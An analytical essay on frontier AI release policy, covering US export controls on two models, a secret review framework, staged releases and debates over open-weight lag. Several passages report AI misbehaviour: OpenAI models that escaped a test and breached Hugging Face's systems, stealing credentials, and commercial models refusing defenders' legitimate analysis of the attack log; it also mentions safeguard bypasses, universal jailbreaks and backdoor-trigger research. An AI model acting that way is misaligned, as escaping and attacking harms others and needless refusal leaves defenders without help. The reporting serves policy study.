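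As written, this is an absolute threshold based on capability. Cooper, Cease and colleagues see it as a possible departure from the compute figures the federal government used before (*New AI Executive Order*, 2026). They also report that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

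A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

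Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have either model, including foreigners in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

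Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

A second letter, on 26 June, permitted access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 restricted. The less protected model returned first because the government chose who could use it instead of relying on its safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June,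 and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What the bypass showed

Anthropic mainly defended Fable 5 on relative grounds. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws without any bypass, and that recalling products on this standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

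Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. Kimi K2.7 stayed available for download throughout the 19 days.

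The government's supporters saw a much graver problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the account of David Sacks, who by then was no longer the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and officials imposed controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's "recklessness". Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused a fix, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

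The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's tests show that the code in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what attackers could already get, but they do not show what else the same technique might have produced. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the most capable hacking model available. A general failure of those safeguards would have mattered even if the first demonstration was trivial.

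Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal bypass. It also said that government testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic had an interest in these conclusions, but it named the models it had tested, and the government never published evidence for its more serious account. Based on the public evidence, the relative criticism of the order is convincing.

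The outcome of the dispute also supports that criticism. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more innocent coding work. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

The order also named two products without setting a capability threshold that anyone could apply to the next model. An absolute threshold would have required restricting other models with comparable cyber skills, but Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to do so. Some observers suspected another motive, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful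 version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said at a congressional hearing in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

### Is access an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department had apparently never used it before. The other lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

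The most serious objection is that users of a closed model receive only its answers, never its weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and industry relied on that advice. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

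Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as a "deemed export", but that requires a release of the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives little weight to the argument that access to a model amounts to release because users can copy its abilities by distillation. Engineers can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the US the finished program as a deemed export.

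Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called its authority plausible shortly before the letter became public. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyber weapon. But the letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, and it named no controlled item that the models would help someone build.

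The order's breadth is also hard to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using a country-specific power to require licences for all foreign persons worldwide. No court ruled on these objections. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access.

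### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

The order against Anthropic made "voluntary" review less voluntary for other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It launched the model widely on 9 July, after the administration agreed. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the result licensing without a statute.

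On 4 August officials showed the review framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but the White House decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers can train on public ones, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold. De Mooy notes that export rules have long published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will want to review its model. De Mooy also proposes that developers be free to release a model when the review period ends, unless officials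 invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.

Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". The June order had mentioned only a capability threshold. If a model must also be state-of-the-art, coverage becomes partly relative. A model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 would have qualified in June 2026 but might not a year later, when better models exist, even though it could do just as much damage. Many companies with less advanced systems expected to fall outside the framework.

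The exclusion of open models is harder to justify, because nobody can withdraw them after release, whereas developers can withdraw the models that the framework does cover. A company could even avoid review of a dangerous model by publishing its weights. Restricting a model after its weights are published would achieve little, and Axios reported that the framework expressly disclaims any such restriction. That is a reason to review open models before release, which is the only time a review can make a difference.

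The exclusion makes more sense if the purpose is to warn defenders. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had earlier recommended government or independent audits of closed models, especially those more capable than the best open-weight ones, because closed models show what open models may soon be able to do. Reviewing the most advanced closed models helps the government forecast those capabilities and gives selected defenders time to prepare. A relative definition suits that purpose, since the most advanced closed model usually gives the earliest warning. It does not help the government decide whether to allow the release of an open model with similar capabilities some months later, and the framework leaves that decision entirely to the developer.

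## What happened when developers held back their best models

Developers were voluntarily holding back strong models long before governments began reviewing them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote fluent English, but published only a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less than a tenth of the full model's size. It cited "concerns about malicious applications", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version about five times as large. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly to test staged release as a method. It justified publishing the full model partly by comparing it with the version already public,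 whose text readers found almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model). OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but nobody can tell whether the staging prevented misuse or GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm.

### Mythos Preview and the models sold beside it

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public, but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain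 critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Those without access to Mythos Preview could still buy Anthropic's Opus models, which were much weaker at finding software flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the comparison suggests that a company's best model can be far more capable than its second best. Anthropic also planned to test its new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

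Anthropic gave absolute reasons for keeping its best model private, although selling the second-best one made the decision look like a relative threshold. It cited what Mythos Preview could do to the world's software and the lack of safeguards able to prevent it. Its later conduct fits those reasons. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview in June, and Mythos 5.1 followed, yet mythos.one's online guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* still lists Mythos Preview as open only to Glasswing partners. A rule that permitted anything below the developer's best would have allowed Mythos Preview's release in June, even though its hacking skills were unchanged. Anthropic may also have had little commercial reason to sell an outdated model.

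The public waited 63 days for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. As late as 22 May, the company had written that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Anthropic's restraint achieved less than it might have, because within weeks customers could buy similar abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to the extent that its safeguards allowed.

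### A weaker model inside the same product

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic made it fit for public sale partly by sending the riskiest requests to a different model. According to mythos.one, filters check each request, and Opus 4.8 answers any that look like high-risk cybersecurity or biology, or an attempt at distillation. A user who asks for an exploit therefore gets a model from the tier below Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, and that model may itself refuse. Fable 5.1, on sale since 1 September, declines some risky requests and hands others to Opus models.

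This design applies a relative threshold to each request instead of to the whole model. It affects ordinary users very little, since only the dangerous subjects lag behind, and Anthropic can tighten it at any time. It also gives a security engineer a weaker answer instead of none. But it works only if the filters detect risky requests, and Amazon's bypass in June put that in doubt. The fallback can also become more capable over time. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5.5 in this role, everyone would get better hacking help even though the rule, "one tier down", had stayed the same. To make the threshold absolute, Anthropic would have to choose the fallback by testing what it can do, and keep it until safeguards or defences improved.

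Routing also makes it hard to say how good the best public model is. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives scores on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on hardened software. It lists 78.0% for Fable 5 "with fallback", 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 40.0% for Opus 4.8. However, eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the 78.0% to Mythos 5, which is more plausible, because a Fable 5 that passed its exploit requests to Opus 4.8 should score about the same as Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 was well behind Anthropic's underlying model but ahead of the help that an ordinary Anthropic customer could get. A rule that requires open models to trail "the best public model" would have to specify which of these to use for the comparison.

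OpenAI instead gives different users different models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August for approved defenders. It is based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the public used. On OpenAI's internal set of requests for advanced hacking help, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and the public version of Sol completed 1.5%, mostly because the public version refused more often. With its outer filters removed, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench's standard setting, and OpenAI rated both models High but not Critical. Ranking the two by capability would therefore be almost no help in deciding which was safer to sell. In October Anthropic also adopted tiered access, with three levels for security professionals who apply.

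### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai wanted time to test the model and strengthen its controls because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments. Other customers could already use it through Z.ai's own service, but without the most sensitive exploit features. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

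GLM-5.3 has the same base model as June's GLM-5.2. Every improvement came from post-training, the further training of an existing model.

| Z.ai's test results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on hardened software) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built within six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

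*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Z.ai trained the model. Z.ai gave the model tasks in many simulated workspaces and rewarded it for solving them. The company needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some, and a separate grading model checked that each task could be solved. Z.ai deliberately included practice at finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew much more than the company had intended. In the model card, Z.ai acknowledged that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

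Two weeks was too short for most of what a delay might achieve. Anthropic had found that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, so a software maker that learned of one on 14 August might have had a fix ready by the 28th, with no time left for users to install it. Lasting safeguards were never possible for open weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model. The licence adds little protection. It requires a security review only of organisations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

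The delay let outsiders learn of the danger before the weights were released, and it gave Z.ai time to change its mind. Nothing public suggests that the partners' tests came close to stopping the release. The most informative tests came after it. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). The weights were already public, so a bad result could only serve as a warning. The model's download page has shown about 410,000 downloads in one month.

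GLM-5.3 also shows a weakness in any rule that ranks a model on its release date. Suppose a regulator had examined GLM-5.2 in June and approved it because it trailed the best closed models by enough. Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 had all of GLM-5.3 except the extra training, which 59 days later had more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench. A general index would have given little sign of the change. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.3 scored 60, only 7 points higher than GLM-5.2, while the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 63.

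Few outsiders could have done what Z.ai did. It had the staff, the computing power and an existing training recipe, and it has not published the data it used. A criminal group would probably have got much less out of GLM-5.2, but a well-funded company or a state agency might have matched Z.ai, and the model's permissive licence allowed anyone to try. OpenAI's worst-case study had barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, whereas Z.ai trained on a far larger and more varied set of tasks and made large gains. A developer that wants to know how far others could improve its model has to put in about as much effort as the most capable organisation likely to download the weights, and few developers will do that before a launch.

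Moonshot chose to weaken its models' hacking skill rather than delay releasing their weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it in July, well below GLM-5.3's score a month later. For Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, Moonshot cut the hacking data. This method is open to the same objection as a release-date rank, because if a few months of post-training can add the skill, someone else can put back what Moonshot took out.

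### What defenders did with the head start

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start for defenders. By late September they considered it over, because similarly capable models "have now arrived". The repairs defenders made in the meantime are therefore some of the best available evidence of how much a lag helps.

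Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has published two later counts, in September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026) and in November (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The November figure for flaws reported but not fixed comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

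| Date of count | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | Marked fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,499 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

In May Anthropic attributed the low number of fixes to timing. Software makers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained, so Anthropic expected many more patches soon. By 20 August the 90 days had passed for all the May reports. In early September the ledger recorded 202 fixes in total, so at most 13% of the 1,596 flaws reported by May had a recorded fix. The two-week average for patching a serious flaw makes patching look faster than it is, because it excludes flaws that remain unpatched.

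The ledger probably misses some fixes. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and then Anthropic has to detect the change itself. Garrity also notes that the ledger was not updated from May until September. A large part of the programme is missing too, because the ledger never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. By May the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

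Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in Firefox 150 than the ledger recorded for all its projects by November. The gap exists because Mozilla pays engineers to work on Firefox, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies using the publicly available Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A few months' head start can therefore help well-staffed software makers a good deal, and even a second-best model is enough for them to make progress. A longer lag would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed flaws at volunteer projects.

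Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model, but gave only $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but not for maintainers' time to read reports. Anthropic's own staff could not keep up either. By October, its reviewers had checked about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had found, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans projects that ask for it. VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to do the checking, and says the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

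In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the programme "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its results. Mozilla's figures and AISI's tests are evidence that Mythos is better. Schneier's objection about the details is fair, although publishing them before the flaws are fixed would help attackers.

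Nobody knows whether the head start prevented any attacks, because there is no comparison case in which Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Early repair might explain that, but attackers exploit only a small share of all known flaws and may not have been interested in these. Keeping Mythos Preview private also did not keep the flaws secret. By mid-August, Z.ai's models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

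The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Researchers can study a delay only if the company announces it, and calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. A developer that quietly shelved a model, or considered a delay and decided against it, would leave no record to compare. These cases can help identify mechanisms, such as the shortage of people to write patches, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a delay helps.

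### Ranks that leave out private models

A rank based on public models becomes less accurate as developers keep more of their best models private. Anthropic's pause in general releases does not by itself stop it from training new models. Its November filing on automated research relied on models the company expected to have.

Counting private models can also change which releases pass. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days on 3 December is measured from a closed model's public release. If that closed model had already been private for 114 days, as SemiAnalysis estimated for Mythos, Kimi's true lag was about 207 days. A six-month rule would then block Kimi if the regulator counted only public models, but allow it if private models counted too. Counting private models measures the frontier more accurately, but it also makes the rule more permissive because of systems that defenders outside the company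 may never have used.

A long pause in closed releases would turn a relative threshold that ignores private models into an absolute one. Open models would keep improving until they matched the best closed model on sale, perhaps early in 2027 at recent speeds. A rule requiring them to trail that model would then block every further advance, however far ahead the private frontier had moved. The limit would stay at the level closed releases had reached before the pause, even though nobody had chosen that level because it was safe.

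Regulators could ask developers to report their private models' scores in confidence. The regulators would then know how far open-weight models really were behind the frontier, but the open-weight developers subject to the rule would not. Those developers could find out whether a finished model was far enough behind to publish only by applying.

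## The argument over keeping open weights behind the frontier

A rule that open models must trail closed ones would make an existing practice of American companies mandatory. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. Meta, which used to champion open frontier models, delayed its largest, Llama Behemoth, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable models private. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the policy writer Ben Brooks called this practice an unspoken consensus and argued against it.

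### Time for defenders

The case for a gap starts from the fact that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model once it has published the weights, whereas one that needlessly keeps a harmless model private can publish it later. AISI acknowledges the benefits of open weights, which let users keep their data private, let researchers study the model directly, and prevent the supplier from changing or withdrawing it. It treats the existing lag as time for defenders to prepare, but does not call for a compulsory one.

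In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that this time was running out. OpenAI had been releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but other companies had since published open models a few months behind. Brockman expected another open model at the end of the month and thought it likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* identifies the model as GLM-5.3, based on a link in Brockman's post.

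Open-weight models' lack of lasting safeguards may matter more than exactly how many months they lag the frontier. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that attackers also adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. These are good reasons to worry about open weights, but they give little support for a six-month lag, because a hospital that needs two years to replace its systems will not be ready in six months.

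Supporters of open weights can reply that keeping open models behind the frontier protects people less than it seems to. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 cybersecurity plan that criminals don't need the most advanced models and can get meaningful help from "capable mid-tier systems", which fairly describes an open model six months behind. The safeguards on closed models also fail. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals in general, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

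Defenders may not need the restricted models for much of their work, either. Brockman used ChatGPT, running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. One simple website is weak evidence, but it suggests that many organisations could fix many of their weaknesses with models they can already buy.

These replies weaken the claim that a few months' lag keeps the public safe, but not the point about irreversibility. If mid-tier models already help criminals, that supports an absolute threshold at least as much as it supports openness.

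### Brooks's case for openness at the frontier

Brooks would permit powerful open models by default. Governments could restrict one only with evidence that it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. In August 2025 he thought they had little such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* of that year had called AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders unclear, and Brooks judged that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". He also thought policymakers relied too heavily on safeguards inside the model. Banks can block suspicious payments and DNA suppliers can refuse orders, whichever model a criminal has used.

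His other argument is that keeping open models behind would give a few companies power over everyone who needs the best AI, because those users would have to rent it from them. He calls this "digital feudalism". Customers could not inspect the model for hidden faults, retrain it fully for local needs or keep their data from the supplier. When he made this argument, developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models.

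The evidence has changed since Brooks wrote, at least in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are the kind of evidence he asked for, but biology trials with novices gave mixed results. A rule based on his standard could therefore be stricter about hacking than about biology, whereas a general lag would apply equally to both.

Brooks's worry about dependence looks more justified than it did. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, whereas a company running downloaded weights would have kept its model. But this is an argument for having good open models, and most of the benefits he lists don't require them to be the best in the world. Developers made many of those modified Qwen and Llama models from versions already behind the frontier.

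Brooks concedes that the risks of models behind the frontier are better understood, which is perhaps the best argument for a relative threshold. By the time an open model reaches a given level of capability, people have had months to see what a closed model at that level can do. That experience only partly transfers, because the open model will lack the refusals, monitoring and account bans that the closed model had.

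Brooks opposes keeping open weights behind the frontier, but he accepts an absolute threshold of "unacceptable risk", with the burden of proof on the government. If necessary, he would let governments require outside tests before release, disclosure of the results to bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and a documented decision. Someone who wants a strict capability threshold could accept the same procedure and disagree only about which results should stop a release.

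### The industry letter and the Hugging Face breach

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations signed a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has far more signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Many signatories make money when other companies run open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips they run on.

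The signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

A breach at Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, is a good test of this argument. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped during a test. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the models' actions.

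They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The model did in hours what would usually have taken days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company. The developer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defence. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test commercial models on real malicious material in advance and to keep an open model ready.

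The breach is strong evidence that defenders benefit from a capable open model, but weaker evidence that the model has to match the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was months behind the closed frontier, yet it was good enough to analyse an attack by OpenAI's models. Defenders may need a better model to find an unknown flaw before an attacker does, which is probably harder than analysing a log.

Approved access to a less restricted closed model could have prevented the refusals. Brockman advises companies to apply for it before an emergency, so their staff can practise. But such access would not have kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face, and small organisations may never apply. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

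Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos calls this overstated. Publishing a better model gives it to both attackers and defenders, while restricting access gives it only to approved defenders. Publishing therefore helps defence overall only if defenders without approved access gain more than attackers do, which no study has measured.

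### Marginal risk since 2024

Others would judge open models by how much danger they add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues designed a method for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. The table applies these steps to GLM-5.3 and Firefox.

| Step | Applied to GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
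| Specify the threat | A criminal turns a published security fix into an attack before users receive the update |
| Assess the risk without open models | Skilled people could already do this, and so could Mythos Preview in some cases |
| Assess existing defences | Mozilla ships updates every week |
| Find evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 succeeded against six versions out of six, for about $1,000 each |
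| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Mozilla would have to get fixes to users in less than a day to beat the fastest attack |
| State uncertainties | The researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole project, and criminals may lack their expertise |

In 2024 nobody could have filled in the fourth row. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research on cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse to establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they added beyond that of existing technology. That July, NTIA (2024), which also considered marginal risk, advised the US government to watch for risks but not to restrict the open models then available. That advice was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

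But NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after models with the dangerous capabilities had been released. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox provided such evidence only after the model was out.

The method also depends on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and Bommasani's earlier policy brief allowed comparison with either closed models or older technology, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a biology test on which gpt-oss added almost nothing to what other leading models could do. But the best of those other models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so a comparison with a search engine could have been far less reassuring. Judging each release against the last one can lead to the risk creep that the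 Frontier Model Forum describes.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) proposes keeping a baseline that moves with the closed frontier. It would require the most intensive tests and outside audits for open models that exceed that frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and simplified tests and self-governance for those well below it. This would assign scarce testers to the models most likely to surprise them, but a model behind the frontier can still do so, as GLM-5.3 did. The *Framework* also finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing ones, so a developer may not know which group its model belongs to.

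### Openness in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would let models be more open the safer they are shown to be. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness.

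Özcan and colleagues use a 2025 comparison to show why common standards matter. Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive, but they partly acknowledge that higher general scores do not establish that R1 was as helpful to a weapon-maker as Opus 4.

Under this scheme, being six months old doesn't qualify a model for release, which avoids the main fault of a lag. But Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and outside specialists, so the scheme depends on tests that often can't show whether a model is dangerous. The tier for approved downloads is also fragile, because a single leaked copy would make the release public. For the most dangerous models, the sandbox is the only one of these options that a developer can reverse.

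### Small versions of large models

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that any company deploying a frontier model be required to publish a miniature version within one to three months. The aim is to help researchers while giving much less to attackers. The company would train the miniature on the same data as the large model, refine it with the large model's answers, and limit it to between 0.5% and 5% of the large model's parameters. Researchers could then look for faults and remedies in the small model that also apply to the large one. The estimated cost of an 8-billion-parameter miniature is $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

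The proposal depends on whether findings from smaller models apply to larger ones. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in language models and found an adjustment to a small model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour. They translated the adjustment for two larger models, and the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. But those larger models had only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In the experiments of this kind that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller, while the proposed limits imply a ratio of 20 to 200. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in very large models.

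If remedies found on the miniature also work on the large model, attacks may too. A criminal could search the small model for ways past its safeguards, without risking an account ban, and then try them on the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before release, which adds an absolute element to an otherwise relative size limit. Without the check, the limit would allow a miniature ten times larger if the frontier model grew tenfold, regardless of what the miniature could do.

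### When Chinese developers publish anyway

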